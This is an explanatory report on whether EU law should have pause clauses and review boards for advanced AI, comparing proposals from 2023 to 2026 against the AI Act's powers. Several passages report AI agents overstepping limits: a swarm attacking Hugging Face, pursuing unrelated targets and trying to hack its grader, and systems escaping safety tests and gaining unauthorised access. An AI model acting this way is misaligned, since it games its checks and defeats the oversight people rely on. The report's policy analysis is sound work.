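# Pause Clauses and Review Boards for AI in EU Law: Proposals and Objections

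## Pause clauses, review boards and the EU's AI Act

A pause clause is a legal provision that lets a public authority temporarily halt the development, release or use of artificial intelligence (AI) when set conditions apply. A review board is a standing body that assesses advanced AI and either advises on a pause or orders one. European Union (EU) law contains neither under these names, and no EU institution is known to have proposed a draft law containing a pause clause. Other proposals exist, and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, already performs some of the same functions.

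The European Parliament addressed related questions twice in autumn 2026. In a debate on 22 October, members broadly backed international cooperation on AI risks, including with the United States and China, but disagreed over how far governments should go in regulating the technology (Soares, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, 2026). Three weeks later, Parliament passed a resolution asking for closer scrutiny of AI in democratic processes and public administration, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). A resolution of this kind records Parliament's opinion and is not a draft law.

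### An official with a week to act

A case from spring 2026 shows what a pause clause would be for. In April the American AI company Anthropic began giving selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The European Commission, the EU's executive, contacted the company. By 17 April Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier was pointing reporters to the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that providers can follow to show they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Anthropic had committed to the code, and Regnier said this obliged it to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*.

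Officials who wanted more than a commitment had few means to get it. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, director of the Commission's AI Office, told a parliamentary committee that the leap in the model's cyber ability came with gains in its other abilities, and that other models would soon follow. The AI Office had held talks with Anthropic but still had no access to the model. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model as EU considers frontier* that Sioli and Regnier both pointed to August 2026, when the Office's enforcement powers would start.

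Under the law as it stood that week in May, an official could keep talking, remind the company of the voluntary code and wait for August. With a pause clause, the official would instead have had to establish whether the new ability met the clause's conditions, who had authority to decide, and what exactly an order would stop. A review board would have examined the evidence on whether the conditions were met, and perhaps taken the decision.

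Even so, the clause alone would have been of little use to the official, because an authority that cannot examine a model will struggle to show that the model meets any condition. In June Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, and Regnier remarked that Mythos was "not one off", since other powerful models were on their way (Agence Europe, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had still not led to effective access, following a US government export ban (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

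Some of those at the May hearing doubted that the situation was an emergency. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, expected "a pain situation for a few years" but no doomsday, and said companies were already using less sophisticated models to patch their own software. Despina Spanou, a Commission official, wanted member states to finish applying the cybersecurity laws they already had. Both were discussing access to the model, not a pause, but their point still bears on a pause clause because an emergency power is harder to justify when ordinary defences work well.

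### What the press calls a pause

News reports use the word "pause" for three measures that have little in common.

One kind of pause is a halt to AI development, which would apply before any product exists. In March 2023 an open letter with thousands of signatories called for an interim international moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. In Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), Tekla Emborg took the letter as a reason to explore an "emergency brake" on the development or deployment of highly capable AI, in case Europe needs one. A brake on development would be a large step for EU law because, under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments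 made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the amended text.

"Pause" can also mean holding back a finished model or taking it off the market. Anthropic voluntarily held Mythos back by limiting access to selected partners. For cases where an authority steps in, the Act distinguishes withdrawal, which means keeping an AI system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market, from recall, which means getting it back from the organisations that use it or disabling it. Since August 2026 the Commission has had powers of this kind over general-purpose models. A withdrawal does not stop the company from training its next model.

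In Brussels, "pause" most often means postponing the AI Act's own rules. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, said that the EU should pause its AI rules while it assessed their drawbacks. Kroet and Genovese (2025) reported in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* that businesses had been asking for the same thing under the name "stop the clock". Reuters, quoted in PYMNTS's *EU Slows AI Act Rollout While Industry Calls for Clarity Over Leniency*, later described the Commission as "proposing to pause parts" of the law. The result was the AI Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the Act and delayed many of its rules for high-risk systems.

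Stopping the clock is nearly the opposite of a pause clause, because it suspends duties on companies and leaves AI development untouched. The word "pause" is misleading even as a description of the Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned organisations against reading the new law as a broad pause on regulation, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* pointed out that the duties for general-purpose models were neither suspended nor deferred. A headline about an "AI pause" in Europe could refer to pausing either the technology or the law, so it helps to check which one is meant.

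The two debates are linked. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) answered Draghi by arguing that delay exposes design flaws without solving them, and that the Act needs built-in ways to track its effects and change course. The essay is about the drawbacks of rigid rules, but its argument could also support a pause clause, which is a built-in way to change course, provided the clause can loosen rules as readily as it tightens them.

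Pacing differs from all three. It means slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up, while training continues, products stay on sale and the law stays in force. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such a slowdown in September 2026, with third-party evaluators and a waiver from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, remarked that much of this had been law in Europe since August 2025. Days later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, took up the idea in her State of the Union address. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, presented the speech as backing for a slowdown. But von der Leyen promised only to invite the leading AI companies to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts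 to pace the frontier", as quoted in The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Under that approach the companies set the pace with help from public authorities, whereas a pause clause gives authorities the power to compel them.

### The AI Act in outline

The older, similar phrase "pacing problem" describes the reason anyone wants such a power. The legal scholar Gary Marchant used it in 2011 for the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law. The AI Act itself had this problem. As Emborg recounts, the Commission's 2021 proposal dealt only with AI systems designed for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then gained 100 million users in two months, and the negotiators had to add rules for such models to a half-finished law. The resulting Act has two parts, which follow different logics.

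The older part covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, and sorts them by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four tiers:

- Unacceptable risk covers nine banned practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth, a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, has a later starting date than the rest: the amended Act sets it at 2 December 2026.
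- High risk covers uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding on credit and assisting in surgery. Providers of these systems carry the heaviest duties.
- Limited risk brings duties of openness, such as labelling a deepfake.
- Minimal or no risk covers most AI systems.

The Act imposes almost no obligations on a system outside its listed categories. This approach works fairly well for a CV filter but badly for a skill like finding software flaws, because that skill belongs to the underlying model and can appear in many different uses.

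The newer part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The most capable models carry a further label, systemic risk. In the Act this means a risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and able to spread at scale. A model gets the label in one of two ways:

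1. It has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.
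2. The Commission designates the model, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Act's panel of independent experts.

Providers of these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

A rule may cover an ability that its drafters did not foresee. The definition of systemic risk covers Mythos without mentioning "finding software flaws", because it depends on the scale and kind of harm. The drafters of a pause clause therefore have to ask whether the existing duties, and the powers to enforce them, are enough to deal with a new ability. The European Commission has not settled its view in some fields. It has described its regulatory thinking on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little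 supervision, as "only preliminary at this stage".

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, including through fines, until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). In May 2026, Anthropic therefore had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

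Four EU-level bodies regularly come up in discussions of who might run a pause. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and its acts are legally the Commission's own. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and advises on applying the Act. The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts, chosen by the Commission, who advise the AI Office and can send it qualified alerts. The Advisory Forum gives the Board and the Commission technical advice from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia.

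### How the EU makes and changes its laws

Most EU legislation goes through the ordinary legislative procedure, which starts when the Commission proposes a text. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each settle a position on the text and then negotiate. It becomes law only if both adopt it in the same form. Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal but cannot introduce one itself.

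The AI Act shows how long EU legislation can take. According to the chronology in European Sources Online, after the 2021 proposal, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023. The two reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023 and approved it formally in March and May 2024, and the Act was published on 12 July 2024. An amendment follows the same procedure but can move faster. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months later, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. But the Omnibus made targeted changes, most of which eased burdens on business, so a new power to halt AI may not move as quickly.

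Smaller changes can follow a shorter procedure, in which a law authorises the Commission to adopt delegated acts. These supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements" within limits that the law sets. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission can use them to change the 10^25 threshold and to add benchmarks as the technology develops. It must first consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three months. An objection from either blocks the act. Either can also revoke the authorisation. Separately, the Commission adopts implementing acts, supervised by a committee of member-state representatives, to settle practical details such as how it will evaluate models.

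Emborg favoured wide delegation so that the law could keep up, and considered two objections. The first is that delegation lets the Commission decide without the active approval of the elected Parliament or the ministers, though both keep a veto. The second is that companies may be unsure which rules will apply to them next year, which could deter investment. Emborg thought the large sums that the EU and its members were spending on AI mostly answered the second objection. That reply is weak, because public spending is poor evidence of how private investors respond to rules that keep changing.

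The Commission cannot create a pause clause through delegated acts. Article 97 lists its delegated powers under the Act, which cover matters such as the compute threshold, the criteria for designating a model, technical documentation and the list of high-risk uses. The list does not include a general power to stop AI development, and it would be hard to call such a power non-essential. Parliament and the Council would have to write it into law themselves, though they could then let the Commission update some details, such as a numerical threshold.

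## Comparing the proposals to pause or slow AI

Between March 2023 and November 2026, campaigners, AI company staff, one company's chief executive and several governments proposed ways to pause, slow or control AI. Most of these proposals are not pause clauses, but anyone drafting one for the EU can borrow from them. They differ in what would stop, who would decide, what would trigger the stop, how long it would last, and whether anyone would have to obey. A proposal creates a pause power only if a public authority could order a halt and a company would have to comply.

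### The 2023 letter and the reply from Parliament

The open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, had the simplest terms. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Reuters' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023) gives two of their reasons, that AI could spread misinformation at an unprecedented rate and that machines might come to "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" humans. The pause needed no trigger because it would have begun at once. The letter was not binding, and companies went on to train more powerful models.

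On 17 April twelve members of the European Parliament (MEPs), all working on the AI Act, answered with a letter of their own. They rejected some of the "more alarmist statements" but agreed that the rapid evolution of powerful AI called for "significant political action". They wanted US President Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen to convene a summit on controlling very powerful AI. They also urged both democratic and non-democratic governments to show restraint in pursuing such AI, but did not call for a mandatory halt.

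The twelve letter-writers were better placed than most to ask for more, since a parliamentary committee was debating the AI bill that same month. They could have argued for a power to halt training, but the finished Act mostly does not cover development before release.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who now wants a slowdown, still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their safety would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. If he is right, a pause should start when models reach some level of ability, and its drafters should know what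 work they expect researchers to do during it.

The objection is weaker against a pause meant to give legislators time. Six months would have helped the people who were then rewriting the unfinished AI Act. Amodei himself counts more time for public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down now.

### Red lines and a pause on superintelligence

The next large campaign asked for permanent limits. On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations urged governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists the dangers behind the appeal, including engineered pandemics, mass disinformation and loss of human control over advanced systems. The organisers cited international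 agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. They argued that separate national efforts could not manage a technology that crosses borders.

According to Armangau's *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*, the signatories include the MEPs Brando Benifei, who co-chairs Parliament's AI working group, and Sergey Lagodinsky, along with former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta and former Irish president Mary Robinson. The campaign suggested some basic prohibitions, such as barring AI systems from launching nuclear attacks, conducting mass surveillance or impersonating humans, but did not settle on a list of red lines. It also wanted an independent body to implement the rules.

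A red line permanently bans a particular use or behaviour and allows everything else. This suits dangers that people can name in advance. It would have been little help to the official dealing with Mythos in May 2026, whose problem was a capability that had arrived sooner than expected and that software defenders also wanted. A pause clause could still use red lines as triggers, requiring a provider to take a model off the market if it was found to have crossed one, until the provider had fixed it.

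Binding red lines were still some way off a few weeks before the campaign's deadline. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact, hoping that the US midterm elections had weakened President Donald Trump's resistance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which the Future of Life Institute publishes, summarises that report and adds that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, was pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

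PauseAI, a non-profit with groups in more than 14 countries, made a broader request at a meeting in Brussels in late February 2026. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, asked MEPs to support a pause in developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in general. He called the race to build ever more powerful systems without adequate safeguards an unacceptable risk that the AI Act "was not designed to address". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the same meeting that the world was on a path to losing control of AI.

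The only account here of the MEPs' replies comes from the campaign itself, in PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. Saskia Bricmont went furthest, saying that "political momentum is gathering towards a moratorium on AI development". Ondřej Kolář feared that "something terrible might happen" if nobody regulated the pace, and Benifei said that Parliament needed to deal with the risk. In the quoted replies, no MEP promises to formally propose a pause.

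A White House adviser had just said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Fournes answered that the Paris climate agreement and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had both taken shape without full American support. The GDPR is a doubtful precedent because it governs how companies treat the data of people in Europe, whereas a pause on superintelligence would have to stop work in laboratories that may have no European customers yet.

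A law that follows PauseAI's request would also need a usable definition of what it stops. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 defines "super intelligence" as everything that the term "artificial intelligence" covers. Under that definition, the word no longer marks a point at which closer checks should begin. Restoring the older meaning, AI that is smarter than humans across the board, would solve only part of the problem, because a pause on developing such a system has to start before anyone has built it. The law's drafters would therefore need an earlier sign that a project was heading toward one.

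### The AI companies' staff and Amodei's first plan

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the methods and institutions that governments would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out. The employees wanted governments to be able to slow AI development but left open when and by how much, so the headline of Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) goes further than their request.

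A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tried to fill in those details in *How to pace the US frontier*. They define pacing as moderating when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AI above a specified level of capability. This definition is more useful to a drafter than "slowing down" because it requires a capability threshold and a territory. They would begin with American rules and extend them by treaty. In response to the worry about China, they argue that a US slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The EU cannot easily use this argument because most frontier companies are American.

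In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for acting now: AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had been much faster since about that summer. He feared that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

The second reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A reader may doubt that timing and still accept that the incident was a serious warning.

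His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of its own employees. Constantin describes teams with desks, badges and company laptops who would be free to publish what they found. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
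3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard compliance is to verify.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Evaluators of this kind cannot stop anything, but they would have been valuable in the Mythos case, when the AI Office was waiting for access to the model. The overall plan paces development rather than pausing it, since a company moves on once it has taken adequate time to make its model safe and outsiders have confirmed this. Amodei believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

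### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

The second step raises a problem under competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including agreements that limit or control "technical development". A company that delays its own model is making an ordinary business decision, but if several rivals agree to delay their models, they may breach the article, because their customers lose the improvements that competition would have brought.

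Good intentions alone would not make the companies' agreement lawful. Article 101(3) allows some restrictive agreements that bring technical or economic progress, but the companies would have to prove that consumers received a fair share of the benefit and that the restriction was indispensable. If they failed to prove this, each could face a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wants government support for them. According to Constantin, Amodei asks the US government to mediate safety talks between competitors or narrowly permit them. An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, where the Commission applies EU competition law to foreign companies whose agreements take effect in the EU.

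A binding order from a public authority avoids most of this difficulty. In *Ladbroke Racing*, a 1997 case about betting on French horse races, the EU's Court of Justice held that the competition rules apply to what companies do on their own initiative, not to what the law requires of them. Companies remain responsible for agreements that a government merely encourages. The case concerned national legislation, but the same reasoning should apply to an order under EU law, because a laboratory that stops only because it is ordered to has made no agreement with its rivals.

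In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. The company was then preparing to go public. Even if Amodei's concern is sincere, limits negotiated among the leading companies could help them stay ahead. A public authority has no product of its own to protect, though it can also be wrong or too close to the industry.

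The competition-law problem is an argument about who should decide, not what they should be able to order, so it doesn't show that the authority needs a power to halt AI. The authority could instead impose the same safety tests on every company, which would slow them all without any agreement between them.

### Von der Leyen's offer to the companies

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, von der Leyen based the case for a slowdown on what AI companies had told her. She said their chief executives thought it was "time to slow down with regard to self-recursive models", meaning models that improve themselves, and that if the people developing the technology were of this opinion, "then we should be too" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*).

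Companies' support for a slowdown is a weak foundation for a policy. The chief executives disagreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had supported Amodei, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued the day before the speech that competition already gave companies a reason to build safely. If the Commission favours a slowdown because companies ask for one, it also has no argument left when they change their minds.

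Von der Leyen's promises were modest. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the speech's initiatives, lists the invitation to the leading laboratories and continued work with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) names Canada and the UK among those partners. She did not give a date for the meeting with the laboratories or say which companies she would invite.

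The same summary of the speech lists an EU KIDS Act, with minimum ages for social media, and a Digital Fairness Act against addictive design, but no new law on AI safety. Its other main item on AI is a set of initiatives to spread industrial AI in sectors such as health, transport and defence. Von der Leyen saw no conflict between spreading AI and addressing its risks, arguing that Europe could not enjoy the possibilities of AI without doing both.

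Her offer of support also would not shield the companies from competition law under *Ladbroke Racing*. Officials can host a meeting and encourage the companies to slow down, but a joint slowdown that followed would still be the companies' own agreement, and the Commission would have to investigate it.

### International bodies to watch the frontier

Six days after the speech, the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the Commission. The signatories include von der Leyen, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, German chancellor Friedrich Merz, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, and Finland's president and prime minister. They were responding to recent incidents in which AI systems escaped safety tests, exploited security weaknesses and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and to warnings from scientists and executives that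 progress could outpace the means of managing it.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a proposal to require companies to test models before launch and let qualified outside experts assess them. Under the proposal, governments would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would consider creating a new body to write standards, check compliance, and convene governments once AI passed a level of capability agreed in advance.

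That last function comes close to a pause clause, since it has a trigger (the agreed threshold) and a body to detect when a model has crossed it. But crossing the threshold leads only to a meeting, and governments would then decide whether to stop anything. Mandatory testing would have a more direct effect because a company would have to hold back its model until the tests were complete. The statement does not bind its signatories to either measure, and it was not signed by the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan or India, which together produce most of the leading models.

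Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk says that campaigners want the EU to support it, but does not describe its membership or powers. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, through which the G20 countries monitor the financial system and coordinate its regulation. That board's recommendations are not legally binding on its members. If Canada intends its board to work the same way, the board could warn governments and compare their rules, but each government would keep the power to halt an AI model.

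Bello argues for cooperation between Canada and the EU to gain visibility into the most capable AI models, rather than to order a pause. These models are often unreleased, so governments outside the United States may know little about them. Bello wanted the two sides to use their Montreal summit to demand this visibility together. An international body with good access to such models could supply the evidence for a European pause, even if it had no power to order one.

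France had not signed the September statement. Its alternative was President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call, published on 9 November and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) opens with a shared responsibility to build advanced AI that is safe and widely available. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the companies promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) objected that the call lacked teeth. Such mechanisms would help a regulator, because an order to stop achieves little if the company cannot obey it quickly, but the call lets the company decide whether to use them.

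### Asking the EU to use the powers it has

The non-profits CeSIA and The Future Society had helped organise the red lines campaign in 2025. In November 2026 they joined the Swiss group Pour Demain in an open letter to the European Council, which consists mainly of the EU's heads of state and government. The MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper also signed, as did Stuart Russell. The signatories argued that the year had brought a seismic shift in systemic risk because the latest models, most notably Mythos, had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities, and AI systems that had escaped control had attacked European computer systems.

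According to Uuk's summary, the signatories first asked for full enforcement of the AI Act and the Code of Practice. The Commission had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about safety incidents, and the signatories wanted it to be ready to go further, from evaluating models to removing them from the market and imposing fines. Second, they wanted the EU to check what companies report about themselves, such as how much computing power they have used and how their models performed in tests. Third, they wanted the EU to support Canada's board. They argued that these measures would benefit European companies.

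The summary contains no request for a pause clause, although some signatories had campaigned for much stronger limits. They may have left it out for speed, since the Commission can use an existing power without waiting for a new law, or because they thought the existing powers sufficient for a model on the European market. In either case, anyone proposing a new clause has to name a situation that the present law cannot handle. The most obvious candidate is the training of a dangerous model that its maker has not yet released.

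### Amodei's power to block

Amodei's second essay, an outline for American legislation, deals with that situation directly. Lotz (2026) reported on it on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In June Amodei had already called for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Axios (2026) ran the headline *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. The November outline adds detail and also covers models that a company is still training or using only internally.

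Lifland (2026) quotes the proposal's main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a commercial release, internal use or training run that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", but only through a well-defined administrative process that guarded against arbitrary or secret decisions.

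The quoted provisions are very nearly a pause clause, although Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. His positions are consistent because he rejects a halt to the whole field but accepts a halt to one model that fails its assessment. An EU drafter could adopt the same distinction, and would then face much weaker objections than the signatories of the 2023 letter did. The quoted provisions lack a time limit and a rule on how a blocked company gets permission to resume.

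Lifland supports the power but doubts that any procedure can save officials from having to make contested judgments, because the science of assessing AI risk is too immature. He still thinks a government should make those judgments rather than trust companies to assess the dangers of their own work.

The outline also includes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The company could still carry on other work, so the measure pauses only one use of a model. The pause would start automatically, so officials would not have to prove a danger each time, but somebody would still have to decide which models count as significantly more capable.

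In Lifland's modelling, the wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous.

Anthropic has started on a smaller scale. It is trying out a 14-day wait and has delayed one pretraining run, the long first stage of training, by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would push the same two milestones back by about two and four weeks if Anthropic kept to it for every model. The six-week delay, which happened once and let research continue, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The comparison favours the 14-day wait because it would apply repeatedly,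 but it still suggests that drafters may achieve little with a long halt to one activity if researchers can spend the time on another.

Other critics think the approach is too mild. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small, and considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". But Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that obeying it should not shield companies from liability for harm. An EU clause would raise a similar question about how far member states could go beyond it.

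The deeper disagreement is about how long safety work will take. Amodei expects an extra year or two to make a large difference. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low needs a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international deal. Under his plan, if the talks failed and China was determined to race, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. A power to block individual models could satisfy someone who shares Amodei's estimate, but on Lifland's it would only be a start, because nothing short of an agreement that includes China would be enough.

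### The proposals side by side

Of the proposals in the table below, only Amodei's blocking power would create a standing power to pause AI, and he designed it for the United States. The 2023 letter and PauseAI's request each sought one general pause, which a government could impose without gaining the power to order another. None of the proposals is a draft EU law. "Not set" means the proposal, as its supporters or the press have described it, leaves the point open.

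| Proposal | What stops | Who decides | Trigger | How long | Does it bind? | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if they delay | None; immediate start | At least six months | No | One general pause |
| Letter from 12 MEPs, April 2023 | Nothing | World leaders at a summit | None | Not set | No | Call for political action |
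| Red lines, September 2025 | Forbidden uses and behaviours | Governments, with an independent body | Crossing an agreed line | Permanently | Yes, if governments agree | Prohibition |
| PauseAI, February 2026 | Development of superintelligence | Governments | Not set | Not set | Only if governments legislate | One general pause |
| AI employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | US government, with other countries | Not set | Not set | No | Preparation for pacing |
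| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing; progress slows | Companies, with government support | Safety work falling behind | Until safety work catches up | Only Anthropic's own promise on evaluators | Pacing |
| Von der Leyen, September 2026 | Nothing | Companies, with Commission support | None | Not set | No | Support for pacing |
| Statement by 21 countries and the Commission, September 2026 | Release, until testing is complete | Governments, possibly with a new UN body | Launch of a model; agreed thresholds for convening states | Duration of the tests | No | Monitoring and testing |
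| Canada's Technology Stability Board | Not set | International board | Not set | Not set | Not set | Probably monitoring |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Systems that a company chooses to shut down | Companies | Not set | Not set | No | Voluntary safeguard |
| Open letter to the European Council, November 2026 | Sale of models that break existing rules | Commission | Breach of the AI Act | Not set | Yes, under existing law | Enforcement |
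| Amodei's blocking power, November 2026 | A release, internal use or training run | US government | Unacceptable risk to the public | Not set | Yes, if Congress legislates | Pause power |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve later ones | The law itself; an agency may extend it | Significantly greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days at first | Yes, if Congress legislates | Pacing by an automatic, partial pause |

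## Checking what EU law can already stop

An obvious objection to a pause clause is that the AI Act already contains one. The Commission came close to making this objection in May 2026, when MEPs complained that EU rules could not deal with Mythos. Despina Spanou replied that the EU's cybersecurity framework was "designed to be future-proof", and Lucilla Sioli said that from August the Commission could restrict a model's availability in Europe "in extreme cases", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

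The objection holds for a model that is on the European market and violates the Act. It is doubtful for a model that fully complies but is still dangerous, and it mostly fails for a model that a company is still training or uses only internally.

### From a warning to a withdrawal

The Act's enforcement steps for general-purpose models run from a warning to a fine, but the Commission doesn't have to take them in order. It can open an inquiry without a warning from the Scientific Panel.

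The panel's own tool is the qualified alert. An alert needs the votes of a simple majority of members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The European Commission has recruited 60 experts, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page, so with every seat filled an alert needs 31 votes. The standard of proof is low. Under the Commission's *Article 90* text, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk label. It must give its reasons and describe the facts. An alert does not stop anything by itself. The Commission then informs the AI Board and may use its powers to look into the matter, but it does not have to.

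Under *Article 91*, the Commission can then ask the provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep, plus any other information needed to assess compliance. The panel can prompt a request if it needs information for its own work. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers.

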